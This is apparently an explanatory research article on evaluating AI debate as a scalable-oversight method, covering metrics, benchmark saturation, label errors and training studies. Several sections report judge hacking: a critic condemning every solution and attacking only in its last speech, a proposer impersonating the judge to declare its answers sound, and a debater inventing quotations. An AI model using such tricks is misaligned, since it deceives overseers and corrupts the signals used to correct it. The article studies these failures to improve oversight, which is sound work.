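Debate caught many more errors without losing right solutions, so a better strong model would shrink the gain but not reverse these rankings unless *s* or *d* changed. With the Qwen strong model, which solved 74% of the problems, debate raised the judge's accuracy by 7.6 points over consultancy. If the strong model solved 97% and nothing else changed, the gain would be about 1 point, and the judge in debate would still score lower than a judge that always agreed with the strong model.

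Letting the critic agree also has a drawback. A commenter on the June update called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs to test real opponents. Elasky and colleagues replied that they plan to train models on a version in which neither side gains anything by agreeing, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. If the strong model is nearly always right and the critic usually agrees with it for that reason, most rounds of this training would produce no reward.

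### Giving the judge more wrong answers

Assigning the strong model the wrong answer half the time is the simplest way to prevent high accuracy through agreement alone, and every question then provides evidence about both *s* and *d*. An experimenter could measure both this way, then use the formula to predict accuracy for a strong model that is right 97% of the time.

The prediction would probably be too favourable. When Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and open consultancy, judges accepted right answers about equally often in both, but caught fewer wrong answers when the model had chosen them itself. Assigned errors fall on easy questions as well as hard ones. Models are also trained to be honest, which may make them argue poorly for answers they would reject. A judge that catches assigned errors may therefore still miss mistakes the model believes are correct.

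Experimenters can study the strong model's sincere mistakes by enriching the sample with problems it gets wrong. They have the model solve a large number of problems, then hold debates on all the ones it gets wrong and an equal number that it gets right. At 97% accuracy, finding 100 errors takes about 3,300 solved problems but only 200 debates. If each debate costs $1.55, as Elasky and colleagues estimate for their Opus models on the puzzles, the debates cost about $310, compared with more than $5,000 for debating every problem. The strong model still has to solve all 3,300 problems, and someone should check the answer key for the 100 apparent errors, since mistakes in the key are concentrated there.

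Enrichment doesn't remove the difference in difficulty between the problems the strong model gets right and those it gets wrong. A judge could score well by rejecting solutions to problems that look hard, without finding any flaws. Sampling several solutions to each problem and keeping one right and one wrong would prevent this, but it leaves out problems the strong model always gets wrong. Those consistent errors may be the hardest for a judge to catch, especially if the judge shares the misunderstanding behind them.

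A person who judges many enriched cases will also notice that half the solutions are wrong and become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. The experiment then measures how well people find errors when they expect them, which is a more favourable condition than supervising a model that has been right 50 times in a row. For training, a commenter on Roger's post makes a virtue of this, suggesting that developers concentrate supervision on the cases where the model errs. (Using harder problems also produces more errors, if the strong model finds them hard too.)

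### Measures that don't reward constant agreement

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their agent score difference to avoid assumptions about how often the strong model tells the truth. Its basic form is

agent score difference = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after the model argues for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 after the model argues for that instead. The difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29, so the model scores higher by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, so the model gets the full score whichever answer it argues for.

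They also use the score to predict which side a model would choose if its choice depended on its reward. The smaller the parameter β, the more strongly the model responds to the difference in reward. With a score difference of 0.29, a model would argue for the right answer about 95% of the time if β were 0.1, and about 57% of the time if β were 1. The strong model's accuracy then depends on the protocol's incentives rather than on its earlier training.

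The measure needs arguments for both answers, so it has the same weakness as assigned protocols. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on current models' ability to imitate both honest and deceptive behaviour reasonably well when prompted.

Other measures need only the judge's verdicts. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of *s* and *d*, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. *Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing, is *s* + *d* − 1, which gives that judge 0 and a perfect judge 1. Either can be calculated from the other. If the judge gives all-or-nothing verdicts, the squared-error version of the agent score difference that the 2025 study reports is twice Youden's J.

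If the strong model is trained with a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, Youden's J is its average reward for right answers minus its average reward for wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues say that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether or not the consultant had chosen correctly. Taken literally, this means a J of 0, so the judge's rewards would give the consultant no reason to prefer right answers.

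The *Matthews correlation* measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth, from −1 to 1. If *r* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, it equals

J × √( a(1 − a) / r(1 − r) )

For the invented protocols, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Consultancy / debate, strong model 84% right | Consultancy / debate, strong model 97% right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.9% / 85.3% | 94.5% / 91.6% |
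| Balanced accuracy | 56% / 69% | 56% / 69% |
| Youden's J | 0.12 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.38 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.24 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.60 |

Only accuracy reverses the ranking here. Debate still scores higher on the Matthews correlation and macro-F1, but both change with the strong model's accuracy even though the judge's skill stays the same, so they are poor measures for comparing experiments with different strong models or problem sets.

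None of these measures makes up for having too few wrong answers to judge. If the strong model is right on 97% of 128 questions, its four wrong answers determine half of the balanced accuracy. Changing the verdict on one wrong answer moves the score by 12.5 points, while changing the verdict on one right answer moves it by 0.4.

Accuracy is still the right measure for someone who minds every wrong verdict equally. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that is right 97% of the time, the invented debate catches 9 more errors than consultancy but also rejects 39 more right answers, so debate is worth choosing only if missing an error is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Elasky and colleagues argue that missed errors are worse in training, though they don't say how much worse. Their reason is that missed errors teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while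 rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because their proposers were right more often than not and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree. They feared that accuracy would reward this habit. For each kind of verdict, accepting or rejecting, F1 is

2 × correct verdicts of that kind / (all verdicts of that kind + all solutions that deserved one)

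Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

The commenter who questioned the lack of real opponents also thought macro-F1 could unfairly favour debate. Suppose half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random, one accepting 50% of solutions and the other 90%. The commenter put their scores at 0.5 and 0.18, which would make the first judge look far better even though both are guessing.

The direction is right, but the size is wrong. The second judge's F1 is 0.64 for accepting and 0.17 for rejecting, so its macro-F1 is about 0.40. A 10-point difference between two judges with no skill would still be a serious flaw, because the gains at issue were 14 to 16 points.

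In their reply, Elasky and colleagues used the Opus pair to defend the choice. They said that the judge in consultancy always agreed with the consultant, which would give it an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The arithmetic is correct for a judge that always agrees, since its F1 is 0.756 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. But the actual judge didn't always agree. According to the counts in their paper, it rejected 14 of 47 wrong solutions and 3 of 72 right ones, and its macro-F1 was 0.615.

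They answered the objection better by testing it on real data. In the stronger Qwen pair on programming problems, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that accepted those shares at random would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so different rates of agreement explain about 1 point of debate's 14-point gain. They also recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is 0 for any random judge, and found that debate's advantage remained significant in all five pairings where they had reported one.

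The choice of measure makes the most difference on the mathematics problems. These are debate's gains over consultancy there, in percentage points:

| Strong model / judge | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 2.3 (not significant) | 1.5 (not significant) |

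The stronger Qwen pair gained more than twice as much from debate as the gpt-oss pair in macro-F1, about as much in balanced accuracy, and half as much in accuracy.

The stronger Qwen pair's figures are also hard to reconcile. If macro-F1 starts at 0.535, gains of 6.3 points in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in accuracy should raise it by roughly 10 points at most. The researchers may have calculated the figures on different sets of verdicts. The balanced-accuracy gain of about 6 points is the safer estimate until they publish how many right and wrong solutions were accepted and rejected, as they did for the puzzles and programming problems.

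## Making a capability gap when both models can solve the problems

The best models now solve nearly all of GSM8K and MATH, and many models that could serve as judges aren't far behind. With so few errors to measure, no choice of measure helps much. An experimenter who wants a strong model and a weak judge has to create the gap, either by handicapping one of the two or by using harder problems. That choice affects which real situation the experiment resembles.

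### Saturation without contamination

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In an oversight experiment, saturation means models score so high that no protocol can measurably improve on the result. This can happen if the judge makes no errors for a debate to correct, or if the strong model makes no errors for the judge to catch.

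A judge can be saturated without having seen the problems before. If it reads the pencil problem for the first time, works out 27 and rules correctly, the debate cannot improve its ruling. Writing new problems of the same difficulty therefore removes contamination but not saturation, because a judge that solves 96% of GSM8K without having seen it before will also solve about 96% of new grade-school problems.

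Both benchmarks reached this state quickly. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K less than two years after the benchmark's release. On MATH, the best scores rose from about 5% to over 90% by 2024, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In January 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard were Gemini 3 Pro (96.4%), Grok 4 (96.2%) and GPT-5 (96.0%). Each led the next by one problem out of 500, which is within the margin of error of about ±1.6 points. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

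If a judge is right on 96% of those 500 problems, it makes 20 errors. A debate that corrected 30% of those errors without turning any correct verdict into a wrong one would be very good, but it would change only six verdicts.

### How wrong labels lower the ceiling

Errors in the answer key and ambiguous questions account for some of the missing few percent. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 random problems from the GSM8K test split and checked those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key. It found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions, together 2% of the sample.

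Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. Among 300 GSM8K problems, they found 26 that were badly written and one with a wrong answer in the key. That is 9% of the problems, although their introduction says 5%. One problem starts with ten cattle stalls and then divides the new cows among "the twenty stalls". This method misses any faulty problem on which all the models agree with the key, so the true numbers could be higher.

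If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the judge's verdicts are truly right with probability *p*, then

measured accuracy = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%. A judge that is truly right 98% of the time scores 93.2%, so a debate that removed half of its remaining errors would raise its score by 0.9 points. (A score above the ceiling would be a sign of contamination, since the judge would have to reproduce the key's mistakes.)

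Some of the errors that remain on saturated benchmarks are real model errors rather than label errors. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 old benchmarks, no model they tested was perfect on most of them. An experimenter can therefore still find real errors to oversee on easy problems, but has to clean the labels first and will not find many.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that label errors from GSM8K reappear unchanged in later benchmarks built from it, sometimes in many generated variants of one problem. Checking the wording of an old problem before changing its numbers to make a new one can help avoid copying such errors.

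Elasky and colleagues dropped four benchmarks as saturated: the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, the first version of ARC-AGI, and the programming set HumanEval+. They dropped three others, Omni-MATH and the programming sets APPS and BigCodeBench, because their labels were unreliable.

Bad labels can do more harm to debate than to other protocols. One BigCodeBench task asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and end dates. The series from 1 to 10 January should therefore have ten dates, but the test was written to expect nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the judge's decision was scored as wrong. Elasky and colleagues argue that debate suffers most because a critic can gain by pointing out a conflict between the instructions and the test, while a consultant arguing alone cannot.

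### Ways to restore a gap

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments made the debaters stronger than the judge by hiding a text from the judge, by using larger models as debaters, or by letting only the debaters reason in writing. On mathematics problems, where nothing is hidden, the options are to handicap either the strong model or the judge, give one side a tool, or find harder problems.

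Handicapping the strong model usually means cutting its reasoning short. The model then makes mistakes again, but they are the kind that come from too little reasoning, such as arithmetic slips or missed cases. A patient judge can find these without help. The experiment therefore resembles a person checking the output of a fast, cheap model, and it poorly represents supervising a system whose errors lie in steps the supervisor can't follow.

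A length limit can also change how the model writes. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examines a well-known experiment in which RLHF seemed to teach models to mislead people. In the programming part, the model had only 384 tokens per answer, which may have pushed it towards dense programs. In the reading comprehension part, fixing bugs and switching to a newer model reversed the result, and RLHF then appeared to improve the model's real performance. Such details can make a model appear to exploit its judge.

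A researcher can weaken the judge by choosing a smaller model or by limiting how much it may reason. A smaller judge resembles the previous-generation model that a developer might use to grade the next one. A judge whose reasoning is limited is more like a person with two minutes for each answer. Limiting reasoning makes the judge worse at solving problems, as intended, but also worse at checking arguments, an ability the experiment should not affect. If the strong model still solves nearly everything, a weak judge can score well by agreeing with it.

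Giving only the debaters a tool, as in the calculator experiment on GSM8K, resembles supervising a system that has run a simulation the supervisor can't repeat. But a calculator adds little when a model already does grade-school arithmetic reliably, and in practice a supervisor could use one too.

Harder problems most closely match the situation that worries researchers, because the strong model is ahead through skill alone. Elasky and colleagues chose three collections of olympiad-style problems with checkable answers: OlymMATH-Hard, UCMO and AnswerBench-IMO. They had to correct many labels in AnswerBench-IMO. Across their tasks, their stronger proposers solved 55% to 78% of the problems, which leaves many errors to catch.

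Models soon learn to solve harder problems too. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at the 15 problems in the harder half of HMMT, a student competition. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 78% and solved all but one of them at least once. Other models had solved that one. The next level of difficulty had only five problems, and some model had solved each of them at least once. An experimenter who wants competition problems that the strong model regularly fails therefore has a small and shrinking supply.

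### Training on MATH with short answers

In 2026, two groups trained models through debate on mathematics and created the capability gap in different ways. Wells and colleagues used only the two hardest levels of MATH. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both the proposer, who writes a solution, and the critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, in the first set of runs and the Qwen model itself in the second.

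Kenton and colleagues (2026) say that the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before any training, both as a solver and as a judge of solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues capped each piece of writing, including the private reasoning, at 768 tokens.

Wells and colleagues compared four ways of training the proposer:

- reward from the answer key
- reward from the judge, with no critic (they call this consultancy)
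- reward from the judge after one critique
- reward from the judge after a critique, a rebuttal by the proposer and a last word from the critic

With the small judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and the two debate runs finished between the consultancy and answer-key runs, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the four accuracy curves were not well separated. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, at least at the start of training. The problems, the debaters and the cap were the same in both sets of runs, so this is a clear case in which a saturated judge made any difference between protocols hard to see.

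The evidence for debate is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. The curves come from a single random seed, and they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

Wells and colleagues also found judge hacking, in which training teaches a model to win the judge's votes by means other than being right. In the longer debates with the small judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it would first agree that the solution looked correct, then attack it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic for every rejection,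 deserved or not, and give it the last word.

The proposer's accuracy kept rising even though the judge got worse, probably because of how rewards were calculated. Each problem had eight debates, and each proposer's reward was compared with the average of the eight. A judge that becomes harsher towards every solution also lowers that average, so the proposer still gains by being right as long as right solutions do better than wrong ones.

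For example, suppose the proposer is right 85% of the time, and the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 77%, and a right solution earns 40 points more on average than a wrong one. After the critic learns to bully the judge, the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy drops to 40%, but a right solution still earns 25 points more on average.

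Saturation would do more damage to this kind of training. If a proposer is right 97% of the time, all eight of its attempts are right on about 78% of problems (0.97⁸). Any differences in reward among those eight can only reflect the judge's tastes and mistakes, so the model learns to please the judge. At 70% accuracy, this happens on only about 6% of problems. (Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes groups of eight right answers more common in both cases.)

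### Training on problems the model had not mastered

Kenton and colleagues avoided the cap by using a private set of harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge correctly solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the held-out ones.

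The strong model began slightly below that level. It had more potential than the judge and soon overtook it, so training created the gap in this experiment. The researchers didn't need to limit the model's private reasoning, but they limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
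| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Even with the judge working alone, training produced a model about 6 points better at the problems than the judge. Adding a critic closed 2.1 points (45%) of the remaining 4.7-point gap to the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is truly higher, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

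Comparing peak accuracies also leaves out debate's main advantage. Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as training went on, while the judge's votes for it kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached its peak later and stayed there. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so comparing the peaks makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice.

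During training without a critic, Alice began adding comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or as Bob and declared the answer sound. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tricks were absent late in the debate runs, although Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because his reward was higher when the judge sided against Alice. His critiques pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problem.

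Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without a critic. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and worsened the decline that followed.

### A judge that can't work the problem out

A judge that solves two-thirds of the problems alone can often ignore the debate. To make it unlikely that the judge would solve the problems itself, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They expected this judge to depend more on the arguments and therefore benefit more from additional rounds.

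The results, presented as curves, were as expected. The weakened judge performed worst with Alice's solution alone, better with a critique, and best when Alice could also rebut the critique. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved with only a critique. In preliminary runs, the standard judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal.

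One would expect this if the standard judge had been filling gaps in the debate with its own calculations. In that case, an experiment with a judge that can solve many of the problems would underestimate the benefit of further rounds to a judge that can't.

There are other explanations, though. The standard judge already did well with one critique, so a rebuttal could improve little. The rebuttal also changes who speaks last, so part of its benefit may come from Bob no longer having the last word.

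Bob bluffed constantly against the weakened judge. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and wrote in capital letters. A judge limited to fifty words and no private reasoning cannot check a quotation, whether or not it could solve the problem, so the rebuttal may have helped mainly by exposing the bluffs. A cleaner test would let the judge reason privately and use problems too hard for it to solve.

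### Selecting arguments instead of training models

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which part of a debate causes an improvement. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment use selection to imitate training. The strong model writes many solutions, the judge scores them all, and the researchers measure how often its preferred solutions are correct. If picking the solutions the judge prefers makes the answers worse, training on the judge's rewards probably would too.

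For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That is more than 52,000 pieces of text and costs about $500 a question. From this pool, the researchers can calculate the effect of drawing *n* solutions at random and keeping the one the judge likes best. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of choosing it is

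(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is chosen 2% of the time when *n* is 1 and 18% when *n* is 10. Raising *n* acts like training the proposer harder. The same calculation can strengthen the critic by favouring the critiques that most turn the judge against a solution.

The team left room for improvement by keeping 28 questions that Sonnet had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. The questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics. This method works with any benchmark that still has enough hard questions, but like other ways of enriching a sample with errors, it depends on accurate labels. A check with 30 questions chosen less strictly gave similar results.

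On the programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal helped further. On the formal mathematics problems, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and a larger reasoning budget for the proposer helped more than debate did.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. This matters because the argument for debate training relies on two opponents improving together, and here an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. The team considers the question unsettled because some runs were close to saturation with any critic present, which left little room for a better one to help, and because the method is too noisy to detect small gains. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques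 helps a lot, while choosing the harshest critique adds little in most settings.

Arcadia Alignment also compared judges with and without written reasoning on the programming problems. Reasoning improved the results mainly when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues saw the same pattern with a stronger judge, which did much better in consultancy but hardly any better in debate. Together with the weakened-judge experiment, these results suggest that a critic mostly points out what a better judge would have found alone, so it can add very little when the judge is saturated.

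### Why the studies disagree about judge hacking

Wells and colleagues found that debate training made judge hacking progressively worse, while Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced it. The studies differed in how they created the capability gap, how they trained the models and how much the critic could write. They also measured different failures. Kenton and colleagues were mainly concerned with Alice winning votes for wrong answers, which a critic largely prevented. In the study by Wells and colleagues, the critic hacked the judge by getting right answers rejected, so debate can reduce the proposer's hacking and still produce a critic that hacks.

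Limits on the critic are the best-supported explanation for the rest of the disagreement. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow much longer until he was winning on almost every problem. They add in a post about the work that accuracy collapsed. So hacking by the critic appeared in their experiment too, on unsaturated problems, without the limit. The critic in the study by Wells and colleagues could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, per speech.

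The size of the gap seems to affect how fast hacking develops. Wells and colleagues found that the critic's tricks emerged more slowly with the stronger judge, and Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge sped hacking up. Neither change determined whether hacking occurred. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that their problems were unsaturated and their model unrestricted. This makes their result more relevant to real training, but on this evidence it doesn't explain why their critic stayed under control.

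The training method could still matter, but nobody has isolated its effect. Wells and colleagues trained for about 100 steps, and their proposer kept improving despite the critic, while accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's unlimited runs. The difference could come from the length of training, the reward calculation or the easier problems. A proposer that can already solve MATH problems only has to learn to do so in 768 tokens, and a noisy reward may be enough to teach it that.

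The difference in method probably also explains a second disagreement. Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was enough, but in preliminary runs Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic was no better than training without one. Selection works on one question at a time and is limited to what the original model already writes. Training can produce a trick that works on every question, such as Alice's impersonations of the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to answer it. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics.

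Repeating the MATH experiment with critiques limited to 100 words would test the main explanation directly. Wells and colleagues estimate that a 100-step run costs $250, so the test would be cheap. If the limit is what matters, it will be harder to keep for harder problems. A hundred words are enough to say that an equation has one real root instead of three, but explaining a subtle error in a long argument may take more, and Kenton and colleagues already worry that their limit keeps Bob from explaining such errors.

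## Right answers and sound arguments

Even when the strong model is clearly better than the judge, the experimenter needs a standard for grading the judge's verdicts. Most experiments with mathematics problems use the final-answer label, so a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer gets the same grade as a good one. The label also works best with short problems, which give debaters little to argue about.

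### Three questions about one solution

A judge may have to answer three different questions about a solution:

- Is the final answer right?
- Is the argument valid, meaning that every step is true and follows from what came before?
- Is the argument complete, meaning that it contains everything needed to establish the answer?

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x. A solver claims that a sum of two terms is smallest where the terms are equal. The terms x and 1/x are equal at x = 1, so the solver answers 2, which is right.

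The same rule, setting the terms equal to find the minimum, fails on x + 4/x². The terms are equal when x³ = 4, which makes x about 1.59 and the sum about 3.17. The true minimum is 3, at x = 2. The rule holds only for positive terms with a fixed product. The product of x and 1/x is always 1, but the product of x and 4/x² is 4/x, which changes with x. A solver who uses the false rule on x + 1/x still gets full marks if only the final answer is graded.

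An argument can also be valid but incomplete. For example, a proof that the minimum of x + 1/x for positive x is 2 might start by expanding (√x − 1/√x)², which can't be negative. This shows that the sum is at least 2, but not that it ever equals 2. To be complete, the proof must add that the sum equals 2 at x = 1.

A valid and complete argument always ends in the right answer, so an answer marked wrong proves that the argument has a flaw, unless the answer key is wrong. But a flawed argument can also end in the right answer, so judging arguments by the final-answer label means accepting some bad ones.

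Validity and completeness are harder to separate, because a generous marker might assume the solver knew about the fixed product and forgot to mention it. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) avoids this by listing a logical error, a missing case, an unjustified key claim and a wrong final answer as separate grounds for rejecting a solution.

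Training on final-answer labels penalises a bad rule when it gives a wrong answer. But if the rule gives the right answer on 95% of the training problems, it is rarely penalised, so training may not replace it, and it may fail much more often on other problems.

### How often right answers come from bad arguments

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects to marking only the final answer, because mathematics has valued proof over assertion since Euclid. How much this matters for oversight depends on how often models reach right answers by bad arguments, and estimates of that vary enormously.

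*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark of problems about inequalities. Olympiad-level medallists wrote 200 new test problems for it. The answer to each is either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, so a program can check it. Four further automated judges check the reasoning for flaws: generalising from a few examples, skipping steps, using rough decimals where exact values are needed, and miscalculating.

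Across 29 models, an average of 43.0% of answers were right, but only 5.0% of solutions also passed all four checks of the reasoning. Grok 3 mini answered 143 of the 200 problems correctly, but only 12 of those solutions passed. OpenAI's o3 had a much higher pass rate among its right answers, at 42 of 74.

Most of the failures were gaps in the argument. On average, 85.0% of solutions failed the check for skipped steps, 59.7% the check for generalising from examples, and only 6.8% the check for miscalculation. The check for skipped steps agreed with human markers on 96% of a small development set, so errors by the automated judges probably don't explain most of the drop. But because a skipped step makes an argument incomplete rather than false, the results don't mean that nearly all the right answers came from false reasoning.

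Newer models do better. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge the full argument in 200 solutions to competition problems. A check of the final answer alone agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict 73.0% of the time. Since a sound argument can't end in a wrong answer, nearly all of the other 27% must be right answers with arguments that GPT-5.4 rejected. Adding a check for completeness raised the agreement to 91.5%. GPT-5.4 isn't a perfect standard, though. The researchers examined the 17 solutions on which it still disagreed with the combined check, and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 13.

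The lowest estimate comes from physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the model repaired the mistake, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the answer. The other two reached the right answer without a valid argument.

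One of those two concerned a mute on a violin's bridge. The question asked which group of parameters in a model of the violin the mute changes, and whether the last one in the group goes up or down. The AI model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude falls, but the last parameter was a frequency. The answer was still right, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

The physics and inequality results differ partly because the studies defined an error differently. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error, and most IneqMath solutions had these faults. Their 24 cases are also uncertain, because the lead author had to settle where the error was in 16 of them.

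Length limits can make arguments incomplete too. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, the share of solutions with both a right answer and a complete argument fell by 10.9 percentage points for the median model and by 31.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models left out important steps or asserted them without proof. Limiting debate turns to 150 words or solutions to 768 tokens may cause similar gaps, even if the strong model could fill them.

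### How the label penalises a careful judge

A judge who correctly rejects a bad argument for a right answer loses a mark under final-answer scoring. If *u* is the share of all solutions that have a right answer but a bad argument, then

score of a perfect judge of arguments = 1 − u

| Solutions | Right answer, argument rejected (*u*) | Highest score for a perfect judge of arguments |
|---|---|---|
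| IneqMath, average of 29 models | 38% | 62% |
| Competition problems, Petrov and colleagues | about 27% | about 73% |
| Physics, any false step | 10% | 90% |
| Physics, no valid argument for the answer | 1% | 99% |

A judge who ignores the arguments and knows every answer would score 100% in each row.

Labelling solutions by their final answers can also reverse a comparison between protocols, because a good critic exposes bad arguments whether or not their answers are right. In an invented set of 200 solutions, 120 are sound, 30 have right answers but bad arguments, and 50 have wrong answers. The judge accepts every sound solution under both protocols. It rejects 6 of the 30 badly argued solutions in consultancy and 21 in debate, and it rejects 25 of the 50 wrong answers in consultancy and 35 in debate. The judge is therefore more accurate in consultancy when solutions are labelled by final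 answer (84.5% against 82%), but more accurate in debate when they are labelled by soundness (88% against 75.5%).

| Standard for marking the judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| Soundness of the argument | 75.5% | 88.0% |

Debate makes the judge much better at recognising sound arguments, but under final-answer scoring it appears slightly harmful. If the instructions ask only whether the answer is right, the judge is wrong to reject solutions that reach the right answer through an unsound argument. The experiment then measures something an overseer may not need, since a person supervising a research model often has to decide whether to rely on its argument.

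Elasky and colleagues give this mismatch as their reason for leaving mathematics out of their May paper, and they illustrate it with two pilot debates. In one, the proposer claimed without proof that a certain ratio is largest for a sequence that falls in equal steps. The critic accepted the claim and checked only the arithmetic. Because the final answer was right, the label doesn't show that the critic skipped the hardest step. In the other, the critic endorsed a wrong answer of 300 to a problem about handing out sweets. The label is enough to detect this ordinary mistake, so only the first debate supports their objection. They consider rubric marking the natural next step, though they went back to final answers in their June update.

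### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Final-answer scoring can also make a poor judge of arguments look good. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 looked for the first wrong step in solutions to GSM8K problems. It passed 97.1% of the solutions without errors, but found the first wrong step in only 4.8% of those with errors. A judge that approved almost everything would get similar figures. But naming the exact step is a strict test. In the physics study, when human experts and a panel of models both marked a step as wrong, they chose the same step only 51.4% of the time.

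Yeadon and colleagues tested how knowing the answer affects a model that checks reasoning. Eight models looked for errors in the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. Their balanced accuracy at telling flawed solutions from error-free ones rose from 63.7% to 79.6%.

The gain came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share of errors the models flagged rose by about 30 percentage points. On flawed solutions with right answers, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. Comparing each final answer with the reference, without reading any reasoning, would have scored 88.8%, more than the average model scored.

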